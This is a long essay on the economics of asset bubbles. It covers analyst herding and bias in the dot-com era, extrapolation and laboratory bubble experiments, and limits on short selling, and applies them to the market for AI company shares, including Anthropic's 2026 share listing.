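The model fits the stock market less well because it assumes a fixed cost of investing. If the investment were a share, the first two purchases should raise its price to about $75. The third person, who thinks it is worth $57, would then stay out, and other people could infer that his clue was bad. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* concludes that cascades are rare where prices adjust continuously, although herding can still misprice assets briefly. Cipriani and Guarino (2015), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, estimated that herding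 moved the price an average of 4% further from fundamental value. An error of that size would explain very little of a boom like the dot-com boom. Cascades seem more plausible in private funding rounds, where investors may decide one after another at a fixed price.

Professional investors may also copy each other to protect their reputations, even if that means ignoring what they know, as Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. In their model, some managers have useful information and others have only noise, and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which are which. Managers with useful information tend to see the same evidence, so disagreeing with a colleague makes both managers look worse, and agreeing is safer.

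Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers may herd even if good managers do not see the same evidence. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of success, gains $100 if it succeeds and loses $200 if it fails. Each manager gets a clue about whether it will succeed, and each clue is right 70% of the time. The first manager gets a good clue and invests. The second gets a bad one, which cancels the first and leaves the chance of success at 60%. At those odds the project loses $20 on average, so the people whose money she manages would want her to decline. But she invests because she wants to look like a good forecaster, and investing will look right six times out of ten.

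Reputation has opposite effects in the two theories. Experts in the advisers model know they are experts and try to stand out, while Scharfstein and Stein's managers are unsure of their ability and try to blend in. Managers can also herd towards pessimism, which leaves a good technology undervalued.

### Why were dot-com analysts so optimistic?

Stories from the dot-com years describe people who feared looking like old fogies. Hong and colleagues recount that Stanley Druckenmiller, a well-known investor who admitted to being a dinosaur of the old economy, announced after a meeting with Andrew Grove that he understood the internet. At Merrill Lynch, the internet analyst Jonathan Cohen used valuation models and could not accept companies' own projections. He left, and the bank hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow those projections.

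The usual, simpler explanation for the optimism is that banks rewarded it. Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers and publish research for clients. Their employers may also earn underwriting fees for helping companies sell new shares, and a company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst has just criticised it. Cook, who runs the American broker regulator FINRA, describes in *Time to Move On* how 12 firms published biased research to win favour with banking clients. The firms settled with regulators in 2003 and 2004, accepting fines and rules to separate research from banking.

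Analysts' careers fit this explanation. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. Extremely accurate forecasters were 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious house. But among equally accurate analysts, those who issued many forecasts above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up. Accuracy mattered less from 1996 to 2000 than before, and optimism seems to have mattered more, though the evidence for this is slightly weaker.

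An employer might promote optimistic analysts because they seem to understand the internet, as in the advisers model, or because they bring in business. Two studies point to the second reason. Hong and Kubik found that brokerages cared less about an analyst's accuracy on shares the brokerages had underwritten. Bradshaw, Richardson and Sloan studied 25 years of analysts' reports and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, found the most excessive optimism about companies that were raising new money and the least about companies that were buying back their own shares.

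Banking fees cannot fully explain analysts' optimism, though. Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006), in *Which types of analyst firms are more optimistic?*, found that analysts at brokers that did no underwriting were more optimistic than those at firms that did. Analysts at the largest underwriters were especially restrained. The study covered 4,505 analysts and 5,006 companies from 1998 to 2000, according to The Harbus' *HBS Research Shows Wall Street Settlement Flawed*. Hong and colleagues treat an earlier version of this result as a sign that something besides banking fees makes analysts optimistic, which leaves room for their own theory. Cowen and colleagues attribute the optimism to trading commissions, a more ordinary explanation. Brokers earn commissions when clients trade, and since few clients sell short, buy recommendations produce more trades than sell recommendations.

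Buy-side analysts offer a better test of whether analysts are optimistic because they are paid to be, since they write only for the fund managers at their own firm and have no banking fees or commissions to protect. *Buy-Side vs. Sell-Side Analysts' Earnings Forecasts* (Groysberg, Healy and Chapman, 2008) examines reports from one large, well-regarded money manager from 1997 to 2004. The firm's analysts made earnings forecasts that were on average 8 to 16% higher than the sell side's, measured as a share of actual earnings, and less accurate. Payment for optimism cannot easily explain these higher forecasts.

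The advisers model could explain these analysts' extra optimism if they were trying to impress their fund managers, but Groysberg and colleagues, who studied only one firm, found more ordinary causes. The firm kept poor forecasters longer than sell-side firms did, which accounted for about a third of the extra optimism. It also did not compare its analysts' forecasts with the sell side's until late in the period.

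In the advisers model, experts exaggerate to impress smart investors. If institutions such as pension funds are smarter than individuals, the model predicts, unlike the rival explanation, that analysts will be most optimistic about the shares that institutions own. Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2005) found the opposite in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, which compared recommendations on 6,337 companies from 1994 to 2000 with the consensus on the same company. Analysts were more cautious when institutions owned more of the shares, and more optimistic when their employer had a banking relationship with the company or a large brokerage business. Institutions can punish an analyst for misleading them because they vote in an annual poll that affects analysts' pay and choose which brokers get their commissions.

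Cowen and colleagues' results point the same way, since they found some evidence that analysts at brokers serving the public were more optimistic than those at brokers serving only institutions. Hong and colleagues had warned that sell-side analysts would be a poor test of their theory, because these analysts' motives are mixed. Even so, the evidence from the dot-com years supports the explanation that analysts were paid to be optimistic much better than the explanation that well-meaning experts exaggerated. Under either explanation, investors who took analysts literally made an error they could have avoided by asking what the analysts stood to gain.

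Some evidence also supports reputational herding. Hong and Kubik cite earlier research they co-authored, which showed that young analysts stayed closer to the consensus than older ones and were more likely to leave the profession after a bold or inaccurate forecast. This explains why analysts agreed with each other, but not why their shared view was optimistic.

### How to test for exaggeration in AI research notes

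Optimistic notes about AI companies would not show that the advisers model applies, since the optimism might be correct or someone might be paying for it. The best analysts to study would be those on the buy side or at independent research firms. If the model is right, these analysts should be more optimistic about AI shares owned mostly by institutions than about those owned mostly by individuals. Price-to-book ratios should also be highest for shares with a mix of both kinds of owner. Hong and colleagues recommend testing both predictions together, because more standard theories can also explain the second.

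A more direct test would compare what analysts publish with what they privately believe, for example by asking them for confidential forecasts. Experts in the model know they are exaggerating, whereas analysts caught up in a mania would give the same figures in private. If the model is right, the gap between public and private forecasts should be widest among analysts who understand the technology and expect to advise many more clients.

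Banking conflicts should matter less than they did in 1999, because regulators now limit contact between analysts and bankers. In December 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed to end what remained of the dot-com settlement, subject to court approval. Newer rules had largely replaced its terms, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). But the settlement dealt with banking fees, so a researcher studying analysts' notes on AI companies would still have to allow for the possible influence of trading commissions.

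It is also unclear which way experts on AI would exaggerate. They would talk AI shares up if clients mainly feared advisers who do not understand AI, and down if clients mainly feared advisers who believe the hype. In Bank of America's October 2026 survey, fund managers were almost evenly split on whether an AI bubble was coming, so an expert trying to impress them might have reason to exaggerate in either direction.

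## How rising prices draw in inexperienced investors

Investors who cannot judge a technology, or tell which adviser to believe, can still see how the shares of companies developing it have performed recently. Many expect a price that has been rising to keep rising, a habit economists call extrapolation. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018) modelled in *Extrapolation and bubbles* how this habit can cause a bubble and then a crash after a run of good news. All the investors in their model can see the share's fundamental value, but most give it too little weight.

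### How good news leads to a crash

The share in the model makes a single payment 12.5 years after it is issued, and news about the size of that payment arrives every quarter. Fundamental traders, who make up 30% of investors, buy when the price is below fundamental value and sell when it is above, but no investor can sell short. The other 70% are extrapolators. They give about 90% of the weight to a "growth signal", which is the price rise they expect next quarter, and 10% to a "value signal", which depends on the gap between price and fundamental value.

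Extrapolators base the price rise they expect, X, on past price changes, and recent changes count for more. Each quarter they update it by the rule

new X = 0.9 × old X + 0.1 × latest price change.

Suppose news adds $2, $4, $6 and $6 to the expected payment in four successive quarters, and then stops. The model's equations give the path below. Fundamental value also rises by $0.90 every quarter, because less risk remains as the payment gets closer.

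| Quarter | News | Expected rise, X | Fundamental value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | $0.9 | $64.0 | $64.0 |
| 1 | +$2 | $0.9 | $66.9 | $66.9 |
| 2 | +$4 | $1.1 | $71.8 | $72.1 |
| 3 | +$6 | $1.5 | $78.7 | $80.4 |
| 4 | +$6 | $2.2 | $85.6 | $93.3 |
| 5 | none | $3.3 | $86.5 | $103.9 |
| 8 | none | $4.3 | $89.2 | $116.1 |
| 10 | none | $3.3 | $91.0 | $108.8 |
| 12 | none | $1.6 | $92.8 | $95.3 |
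| 13 | none | $0.7 | $93.7 | $93.4 |

At first the price stays close to fundamental value, because fundamental traders sell to the extrapolators. By quarter 3 the fundamental traders have sold all their shares, and the extrapolators alone set the price. Since extrapolators give growth nine times as much weight as value, each extra dollar of expected growth lifts the price $9 further above fundamental value. The price jumps by $12.9 in quarter 4, which raises expected growth from $2.2 to $3.3. That increase adds almost $10 to the overpricing in quarter 5, even without any news.

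Without more news, the price increases get smaller. In quarter 8 the price goes up by only about $0.6, which is too little to keep X at its old level, so in quarter 9 the price falls without any bad news. The fall lowers expectations further, and by quarter 13 the fundamental traders are buying again.

Bubbles usually come with heavy trading, which is hard to explain if everyone has become optimistic at once. Barberis and colleagues explain it by letting each extrapolator "waver", so that the weight they put on the value signal varies at random, mostly between 7% and 13%. In quiet times this makes no difference, because both signals imply holding one share. Near the peak the signals conflict sharply, so small changes in the weight lead to a lot of buying and selling. In quarter 7, for example, an extrapolator who gives value a weight of 7% wants about 2.4 shares, while one who gives it 13%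 wants about 0.4.

Large bubbles are rare in the model because they require good news that is both strong and concentrated in time. Overpricing of more than $20 occurs about once every 50 years. Underpricing is much smaller, at most about $2, because fundamental traders can always buy underpriced shares. But this limit depends on nearly a third of investors knowing what the share is worth. If nobody could value a new technology, pessimism might push prices further below their true value.

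Surveys support the model's main assumption. Barberis and colleagues cite 2014 research by two of the group, Greenwood and Shleifer, which found strong evidence that investors extrapolate, including during the internet boom. The group also tested the prediction that trading during a bubble rises and falls with the previous year's return. A correlation of 1 would mean the two moved in perfect step, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

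| Market | Correlation around the boom | Correlation in the two years afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| American utility shares, late 1920s | 0.59 | −0.03 |
| Dot-com shares, late 1990s | 0.73 | −0.14 |
| American houses, mid-2000s | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| An oil fund, 2007–2008 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

People already called these episodes bubbles, so we can't tell from them how often extrapolation causes one. Barberis and colleagues also found that the mutual funds trading dot-com shares increasingly resembled extrapolators until December 1999. This evidence is weaker because they classified funds by whether their holdings had recently done well. A fund that held technology shares throughout would therefore have looked like an extrapolator in 1999 but not in 2001.

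### Bubbles in a share that anyone could value

Outside the laboratory, nobody can be sure of a share's fundamental value, so it is hard to prove that buyers ignored it. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting the value themselves. The classic design comes from *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988). People trade a share that pays a dividend at the end of each of 15 or 30 periods, and they know the possible dividends and the odds of each.

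Porter and Smith (2003), in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, describe a 15-period experiment in which a share pays an average dividend of 24 cents each period. The share is worth $3.60 at the start, and its value falls by 24 cents after each period, reaching 24 cents before the last dividend. The experimenters tell everyone the current value before each period, and participants keep the money they make.

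Even so, Williams and colleagues saw bubbles followed by crashes in 14 of their 22 experiments. Porter and Smith reviewed 72 such experiments and report that newcomers typically drove the price to two or three times fundamental value, and that it nearly always crashed by the last period. Trading tended to start at low prices, so the same people could undervalue the share and then overvalue it. Participants who were asked to forecast prices expected rises early on but missed the turning points, changing their forecasts only after the price had moved. Replacing the random dividend with a fixed one did not significantly reduce the bubbles.

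The design may exaggerate people's errors because its shares lose value on a fixed schedule, which most real shares do not. *Bubbles and Financial Professionals* (Weitzel, Huber and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies that trace mispricing to this feature. Its own experiments used a different design and still produced bubbles.

Teaching people how to value a share is not enough to prevent bubbles. CFA Institute (2014) summarises an experiment in which researchers trained participants to work out fundamental value, checked that they had understood, and then let successive "generations" of traders enter and leave the market. Participants still tended to base their forecasts on past prices, though the more experienced generations relied more on fundamental value.

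### How much does trading experience help?

Bubbles usually shrink when the same group trades the same kind of share again. On Porter and Smith's measure, average bubble size fell from 1.21 among newcomers to 0.75 in a second market and 0.10 in a third, although the last figure comes from only three experiments. Huber and colleagues confirmed in a 2024 replication that experience makes bubbles smaller, according to the *Thar She Blows* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

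Real markets mix experienced traders with newcomers. *Bubbles and Experience* (Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore, 2005) found that even a minority of experienced traders substantially reduced bubbles. In the experiment, as described in an earlier version of the paper (Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore, 2003), six students traded a share that paid either nothing or 20 cents in each of ten periods. Its expected value was $1 at the start and fell by 10 cents after each period. The same six students traded in three of these markets. Before the fourth, the experimenters replaced two or four of them with newcomers.

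In eight of the ten sessions, prices followed fundamental value more closely in the fourth market than in the first. In one session with four newcomers, a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.11 to 0.80. But the study was small enough for the exceptions to matter, and in three sessions the fit was still below 0.12 at the end. Newcomers also earned less than experienced traders. Each trader could expect to earn $8 in the fourth market, but newcomers averaged $6.45 or $6.97, depending on the number of newcomers, while experienced traders averaged $8.53 or $9.10.

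Dufwenberg and colleagues added newcomers only once. A later experiment, also called *Bubbles and Experience*, replaced a third or two-thirds of the traders with newcomers each time the market was repeated. Bubbles had not shrunk significantly by the third market. This repeated inflow is probably closer to a real boom, in which each price rise can attract people who have never seen a crash.

Experience can also stop preventing bubbles when conditions change. *Thar She Blows* (Hussam, Porter and Smith, 2008) reports on 28 experimental market sessions, some with traders who had already learned to trade near fundamental value. When the researchers gave these traders much more cash and made the dividends more uncertain, a bubble returned. Some tendency to bubble remained even when the same people traded in this harder market for the third time. A new technology may affect experienced investors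 similarly, since it makes future profits less certain and often attracts a lot of money.

Finance professionals did better than students in the largest of these comparisons, but they still produced bubbles. Weitzel and colleagues ran 116 markets with 412 professionals, including traders and fund managers, and 502 students. In the main experiment, they encouraged bubbles in some markets by starting with a lot of cash or adding more during trading, and discouraged them in others by allowing short selling or keeping cash scarce. Professionals produced bubbles in a quarter of the markets designed to encourage them and in none of the others. Students produced more and larger bubbles than professionals in the markets designed to encourage them, but did about as well in the rest.

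Weitzel and colleagues then put four professionals and four students in the same market, under one of the conditions that encouraged bubbles. Prices were about as accurate as in markets of professionals alone. Scores on a test of cognitive skills did not explain the professionals' advantage. Weitzel and colleagues think it probably came from experience of real markets.

### Knowing markets and knowing a technology

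Prices in these experiments rose far above fundamental value, even though the experimenters had told the traders how the dividends worked and the traders had no technology, product or competitors to assess. A bubble in AI shares would therefore not show that investors had misunderstood AI, because people can create a bubble in a share they understand completely.

The experience that helped was in trading, especially in seeing a price collapse. An AI researcher may have no such experience, while a fund manager who lived through the dot-com crash may have plenty but know little about AI. If the laboratory results apply to real markets, the fund manager would be less likely to buy just because the price was rising, but no better at judging whether an AI company's revenue could grow tenfold.

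The experimenters deliberately removed technical ignorance by announcing the fundamental value, so the experiments could not measure its effect and do not show that it is harmless. When nobody announces the fundamental value, people who cannot estimate it may rely even more on past prices. They may also turn down a good company whose price has been falling.

### Young fund managers and technology shares

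In *Inexperienced investors and bubbles*, Greenwood and Nagel (2009) looked for the same effect of inexperience among managers of American mutual funds. They used age as a proxy for experience, reasoning that younger managers had lived through fewer booms and crashes. They then compared each fund's exposure to technology shares with that of a benchmark for its investment style, so that a fund specialising in fast-growing companies would not seem reckless merely for holding more technology shares.

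Around the peak of the dot-com boom, younger fund managers invested more heavily in technology than older ones, relative to their benchmarks. Younger managers also bought more technology shares after prices had risen, while older managers did not. Savers put large sums into the younger managers' funds before the peak, which made this difference more important.

The laboratory results would predict this, but young managers differ from old ones in other ways, including their incentives. Fear for their careers should have kept young managers close to their peers, as it seems to have done with young stock analysts, so it does not easily explain why they strayed further from their benchmarks than old ones did. The wish to attract clients explains this better. A manager with a small fund and no reputation may have much to gain from a fashionable bet, and the money that flowed in suggests that savers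 rewarded such bets.

Younger managers may also have understood the internet better. If so, the finding would be evidence against the idea that ignorance of technology inflates prices, because the people who knew most about the product would have bought most of the overpriced shares. Their trend-chasing is some evidence that they didn't understand it better, since someone who has studied a product has no reason to like it more because its shares have gone up. But good news about the internet also raised prices, so a knowledgeable manager who reacted to the news could look like a trend-chaser. We therefore can't tell from age alone whether inexperience or knowledge of the internet explains what younger managers bought.

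Experienced investors also bought. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* concludes that hedge funds and other institutions drove both the rise and the crash, and some professionals bought knowing that the shares were overpriced. The Irish Times' *Stocktake* describes a working paper in which researchers at Queen's University found that newcomers do not drive bubbles, and that many experienced investors ride them and suffer painful losses.

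### Who is buying AI shares?

AI shares have risen in a way that would attract investors who expect recent gains to continue. *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs* (Rao, 2026) reports that technology shares reached record highs in October 2026, and that gains for AI companies had outweighed declines among financial, healthcare and consumer companies. Good news about AI would attract other investors too, so the rise alone does not show who was buying or why.

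The evidence on retail investors (individuals who invest their own money) is indirect. In an article written after 2021, the investment newsletter Firstlinks reported that American retail investors had beaten the market over the previous year. It based this on the returns of a fund that holds the 50 most popular shares among clients of SoFi, an American financial company. The article treats this as a warning, because unsophisticated investors can do well in speculative periods such as 1999 and 2021. But retail investors would also have beaten the market if they had recognised good companies before professionals did. The fund is not limited to AI shares, and its returns do not show how long SoFi's clients have been investing.

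Professional investors' views are easier to find, but they are also inconclusive. In Bank of America's October 2026 survey, fund managers favoured technology stock even though many worried about a bubble. They may have felt the conflict between growth and value signals described in the extrapolation model. But the results would look the same if the managers who worried about a bubble were different from those who held the most technology stock.

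A better test would be to ask the same investors every few months what return they expect from AI shares, and compare their answers with their trades. If extrapolation is driving prices, those expectations should increase after share prices rise, even when profit forecasts have not changed. If inexperience is part of the cause, the effect should be strongest among people who have never owned shares through a crash, whether or not they understand AI.

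## Why informed investors may not correct the price

If buyers who chase rising prices push a share's price above its fundamental value, better-informed investors can correct it only if they have shares to sell and enough money to wait for the price to fall. Some may also make more money by buying into the boom and trying to sell before it ends.

### When only optimists can act

Professionals disagree about AI shares even when they have much the same evidence. Landoni and Wang (2025), in *AI Bubble*, cite a day in October 2025 when the Bank of England warned that share prices were at greater risk of falling, while Goldman Sachs International argued that the market was not yet in a bubble. Miller (1977), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion*, argued that such disagreement raises prices if pessimists cannot sell short.

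Suppose a company has 100 shares, and 1,000 investors can each afford one. Their estimates of its value are spread evenly between $50 and $150, so the average is $100. The 100 most optimistic investors buy all the shares, and the price settles at about $140, the lowest estimate among them. The other 900 may include every specialist in the field, but they can only decline to buy. If the estimates ran only from $80 to $120, the average would still be $100, but the price would be about $116.

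The price also depends on the number of shares. With the wider range of estimates and 300 shares instead of 100, the company would need buyers with lower estimates, and the price would be about $120.

Optimists could avoid overpaying by asking why nobody else is bidding. *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information* (Diamond and Verrecchia, 1987) shows that if investors understand that pessimists are missing from the market, they lower their bids to account for this. The price is then right on average, although bad news takes longer to affect it. The overpricing Miller described therefore requires investors to trust their own estimates too much, and even people who know the technology well may do so.

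Share returns fit Miller's argument. *Differences of Opinion and the Cross Section of Stock Returns* (Diether, Malloy and Scherbina, 2002) found that the American shares that analysts disagreed about most later earned about 9.5% a year less than similar shares they disagreed about least. However, *Forecast Dispersion and the Cross Section of Expected Returns* (Johnson, 2004) showed that rational pricing of companies with debt could produce the same pattern.

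### Paying more than anyone thinks the share is worth

In Miller's argument, the price never exceeds the most optimistic estimate. Harrison and Kreps (1978) showed in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* that the price can exceed that estimate when investors expect to resell.

Suppose an AI company will test a new model in a year, and an engineer and an accountant agree that it has an even chance of passing. The engineer thinks a share will be worth $160 if the model passes and $40 if it fails. The accountant thinks competition matters more than the model and values a share at $90 either way. There are many investors of each type, none of them can sell short, and the discount rate is zero.

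| | After a pass | After a failure | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's estimate | $160 | $40 | $100 |
| Accountant's estimate | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Price without short selling | $160 | $90 | $125 |
| Price if both views count equally | $125 | $65 | $95 |

If the model passes, engineers will pay $160. If it fails, accountants will pay $90. A buyer today can therefore expect to resell the share for $125 on average, and will pay that much now. If they had to keep the share forever, engineers would pay only $100 and accountants only $90. The $25 above the engineers' estimate is the value of being able to sell to someone who disagrees. With short selling, pessimists would push the price down after either result, so buyers would have no reason to pay extra today.

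In Harrison and Kreps's example, two groups of investors disagree about how often a share will pay a dividend. After a year in which it pays a dividend of 1, the share sells for 2.08, although one group values its future dividends at 1.91 and the other at 1.22.

The resale option is worth little unless the two groups keep taking turns as the more optimistic one. In the model in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003), this happens because each group trusts its own source of information too much, so every piece of news shifts their opinions by different amounts. Shares then change hands often, and the bubble is larger when the groups are more overconfident. A small tax on trading would greatly reduce trading but might do little to shrink the bubble.

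The clearest evidence for the resale theory comes from put warrants, which investors in China traded between 2005 and 2008 but could not sell short. A put warrant gave its holder the right to sell a company's shares at a fixed price by a certain date. Share prices had risen so far that more than a dozen of these warrants were almost certain to expire worthless, so their value was hardly in doubt. *The Chinese Warrants Bubble* (Xiong and Yu, 2011) found that they still sold at substantial prices, and that each warrant's entire supply changed hands more than three times a day on average.

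### What it costs to bet against a share

Short sellers pay a fee to the owner of the shares they borrow. If the yearly fee is a fraction f of the price P, and the trader expects the price to fall to the fundamental value V after T years, the trade breaks even when

P = V/(1 − fT).

Suppose a share is worth $100 and its price will take a year to correct. If the fee for borrowing the share is 20% a year, the price can reach $125 before selling short becomes profitable. With a fee of 0.25%, the limit is $100.25, so only a high fee can make it unprofitable to short a heavily overpriced share.

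The formula leaves out risk, which may matter more. A buyer can lose no more than the price of the share, but a short seller's losses have no limit. Anthropic's shares rose 34% in about a week (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*). A $100 million fund that had sold $50 million of them short before the rise would have lost $17 million, and its short position would have grown from half of the fund's value to about 80%. A cautious manager would then have bought back some of the shares, pushing the price up further.

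Most professional investors also manage other people's money. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) modelled what happens when clients cannot judge a manager's trades and go by recent results instead. Their model is about an underpriced asset. Suppose shares worth $100 sell for $80, and a fund puts all its $100 million into them. Pessimism then drives the price down to $60, and the fund shrinks to $75 million. Clients take the loss as a sign that the manager is unskilled and withdraw $25 million. The fund has to sell a third of its shares at $60, even though the expected gain on them has risen from 25% to 67%. A manager who expects such withdrawals will buy fewer shares at $80.

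A price can stay wrong even when a fund manager fully understands the technology, because the manager's clients don't.

Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, is the usual example of an informed investor that did not correct the price. Robertson thought technology shares were absurdly expensive and largely avoided them in the late 1990s. In March 2000, less than three weeks after the Nasdaq peaked, he announced that he was closing his funds. He told investors that clients had withdrawn $7.7 billion since August 1998.

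### Why a rational investor might ride a bubble

An investor who cannot burst a bubble alone may prefer to profit from it. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) modelled this choice in *Bubbles and Crashes*. In their model, less rational buyers keep pushing the price up after it has passed fundamental value. Well-informed traders notice this one after another, without knowing how many others noticed before them, and the price collapses once enough of them have sold.

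A trader who has just noticed that a share is overpriced might be among the first to notice, in which case the bubble could last for many more months. If the share price is rising 2% a month faster than cash in the bank would grow, and a crash would cut it by 40%, holding the share for another month is worthwhile if the chance of a crash that month is below about 5% (2% divided by 40%). Other informed traders make the same calculation and also wait, which prolongs the bubble and makes waiting more attractive. The bubble can continue even after every informed trader knows the share is overpriced, because they do not know that the others know.

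A piece of news can end a bubble by prompting investors to sell at the same time, even if it contains little information about the company. Technical expertise can help an investor recognize that a share is overpriced, but it does little to help them predict when others will sell.

### The company the market valued at less than nothing

A pricing error as clear as the CUBA fund's occurred during the dot-com years. 3Com, which made networking equipment, owned Palm, which made a popular hand-held computer. In March 2000, 3Com sold a small part of Palm on the stock market. According to Slashdot's *A Tour Through History's Most Entertaining Price Anomalies*, Palm's shares jumped 150% on the first day, valuing the company at about $53 billion, while shares in 3Com, which still owned 94% of Palm, fell 21%.

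3Com planned to give its remaining Palm shares to its own shareholders, about 1.5 for each 3Com share. At Palm's closing price of $95.06, 1.5 Palm shares were worth $142.59, so a 3Com share should have cost at least that much, but it closed at $81.81. That price implied a value of about minus $22 billion for the rest of 3Com, which was profitable.

Anyone who wanted Palm shares could have got them more cheaply by buying 3Com. To profit from the mispricing, a trader would have bought one 3Com share and sold 1.5 Palm shares short. Lamont and Thaler (2003) studied several such cases in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* and concluded that traders did not correct the prices because the overpriced shares were expensive or impossible to borrow. Traders can also use options to bet on a fall, but Lamont and Thaler found that option prices reflected the extremely high cost of shorting, so options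 offered no easy profit either.

Investors could spot this error by multiplying, without any knowledge of hand-held computers. Newspapers pointed it out almost immediately, but it still lasted for about two months. Only a few percent of Palm's shares were on the market, however, so relatively few mistaken buyers could set the price. The case does not show that the same thing could happen to a large company whose shares are easy to borrow.

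### Was it hard to bet against internet shares?

In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson (2003) argued that this happened to internet shares in general. They documented substantial limits on short selling, and an earlier version of the paper reported evidence that traders had already shorted these shares as much as they could.

Ofek and Richardson also studied lock-ups, agreements that stop insiders such as founders, employees and early backers from selling their shares for some time after a company lists. When a lock-up ends, insiders who think the price is too high can sell without borrowing shares. After lock-ups ended, internet shares had average long-run returns as much as 33% below the benchmark. They linked the crash to the unprecedented number of lock-ups that were ending and to the insider selling that followed.

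The end of a lock-up usually has a much smaller effect. Field and Hanka (2001), in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, examined 1,948 lock-ups from 1988 to 1997 and found that shares fell by an abnormal 1.5% over the three days around the expiry. That is far smaller than a crash, but it is still puzzling, because investors know the date in advance and should have allowed for it. The expiries in 2000 also coincided with bad news about internet companies' profits, so it is hard to say how much of that year's fall in internet shares the expiries caused.

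Other researchers dispute that shorting was difficult. In *Stocks Are Special Too* (2002), Geczy, Musto and Reed examined a year of records from a large share lender. They found that borrowing dot-com shares was cheap compared with the profits from shorting them, and that most newly listed shares were available to borrow within days. Shares fell around the end of lock-ups even when they had been cheap and easy to borrow.

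If short selling is difficult, betting on a fall through options should also become expensive, as it did for Palm. In *Options and the Bubble*, Battalio and Schultz (2006) compared option and share prices at the same moments near the peak of the boom and found almost no gap between them. Ordinary investors could have bet against internet shares cheaply. Battalio and Schultz found no evidence that limits on short selling had affected internet share prices.

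Palm was therefore probably an exception. For most internet shares, the cost of borrowing the shares looks too small to explain a large pricing error. The risk of betting against them too early is a better explanation of why so few people did.

### Hedge funds bought technology shares, then sold

Hedge funds were the investors best placed to correct prices, since they can sell short and face few rules about what they own. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) examined the holdings of 53 hedge fund managers. These managers put more of their money into expensive technology shares than an investor holding the whole market would have. The gap was widest in September 1999, about six months before prices peaked. The managers tended to cut their holdings of individual shares before those shares fell, so they kept much of their gains.

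The holdings data come from quarterly reports that leave out short positions, so the funds could also have been betting against other technology shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel examined how the funds' returns moved with technology shares and found no sign that short positions had offset the holdings. The funds' good timing suggests that their managers knew prices were too high, but the managers could also have believed in each company until they saw bad news slightly before everyone else.

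Riding a bubble is risky even for skilled investors. Stanley Druckenmiller, whom Hong and colleagues described as a convert to internet shares, ran George Soros's Quantum Fund and held technology shares too long. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said when he left the fund in April 2000.

*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin and colleagues, 2011) traced who was on the other side of these trades. From 1997 to March 2000, as technology shares rose more than fivefold, institutions bought more of the newly issued shares than individuals did. When prices then began to fall, institutions of many kinds sold, while individuals, especially clients of discount brokers, bought faster than before. Griffin and colleagues see this as support for Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. But institutions might also have sold together because they all saw the same bad news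 about profits.

Informed investors may choose to ride a bubble even when they are free to bet against it. In *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, Temin and Voth (2004) studied the trading records of Hoare's Bank, a London bank that made a large profit on South Sea Company shares in 1720. They argue that the bank knew the shares were overpriced. Neither limits on short selling nor fear of client withdrawals prevented it from betting against the shares, but it bought them and sold them later instead. This is only one bank, but its trading suggests that removing every obstacle to short selling would not always stop a bubble.

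### Private AI shares shut out optimists too

Selling a private company's shares short is close to impossible, because a short seller has to borrow shares and deliver them to a buyer. Before Anthropic listed, it treated any unapproved transfer of its shares as void, according to the broker IG (2026), and in May 2026 it warned eight trading platforms that it would not recognize their deals in its shares. An expert who thought Anthropic was overpriced had almost no way to act on that opinion.

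The same rules shut out people who thought the company was underpriced. When Anthropic let employees sell shares at a valuation of $350 billion, investors wanted to buy $6 billion worth, but the employees would not sell that many, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. In an ordinary market, the unsatisfied buyers would have bid the price up. By May 2026, investors were buying shares at a valuation of $965 billion. The employees who kept their shares may have known that $350 billion was too low, though they may also have held on out of loyalty or to defer tax.

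### How few Anthropic shares can trade

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 resembles the conditions in Miller's argument, with many interested buyers and few shares. The final offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). That was 8.4% of the 13.4 billion shares in existence, according to MarketWatch's calculation from the prospectus (*The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). News reports that valued the company at $1.5 trillion when the share price was about $83 must have counted some 18 billion shares, presumably including those that employees and lenders may receive later, which would make the offering about 6% of the company. Existing shareholders supplied only 23.6 million of the offered shares, and the rest were new, according to Anthropic's pricing announcement (2026).

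Lock-ups cover most of the rest. They usually last 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, but Anthropic's end in stages. Employees and non-founder directors and officers could sell up to 10% of the group's locked-up holdings from the first day of trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The table shows the most that holders could sell at each stage, using MarketWatch's figures.

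| Date | Newly saleable shares | Total that could trade | Share of 13.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026, the offering | 1,127 million | 1.13 billion | 8% |
| 19 November 2026, employees and others | 315 million | 1.44 billion | 11% |
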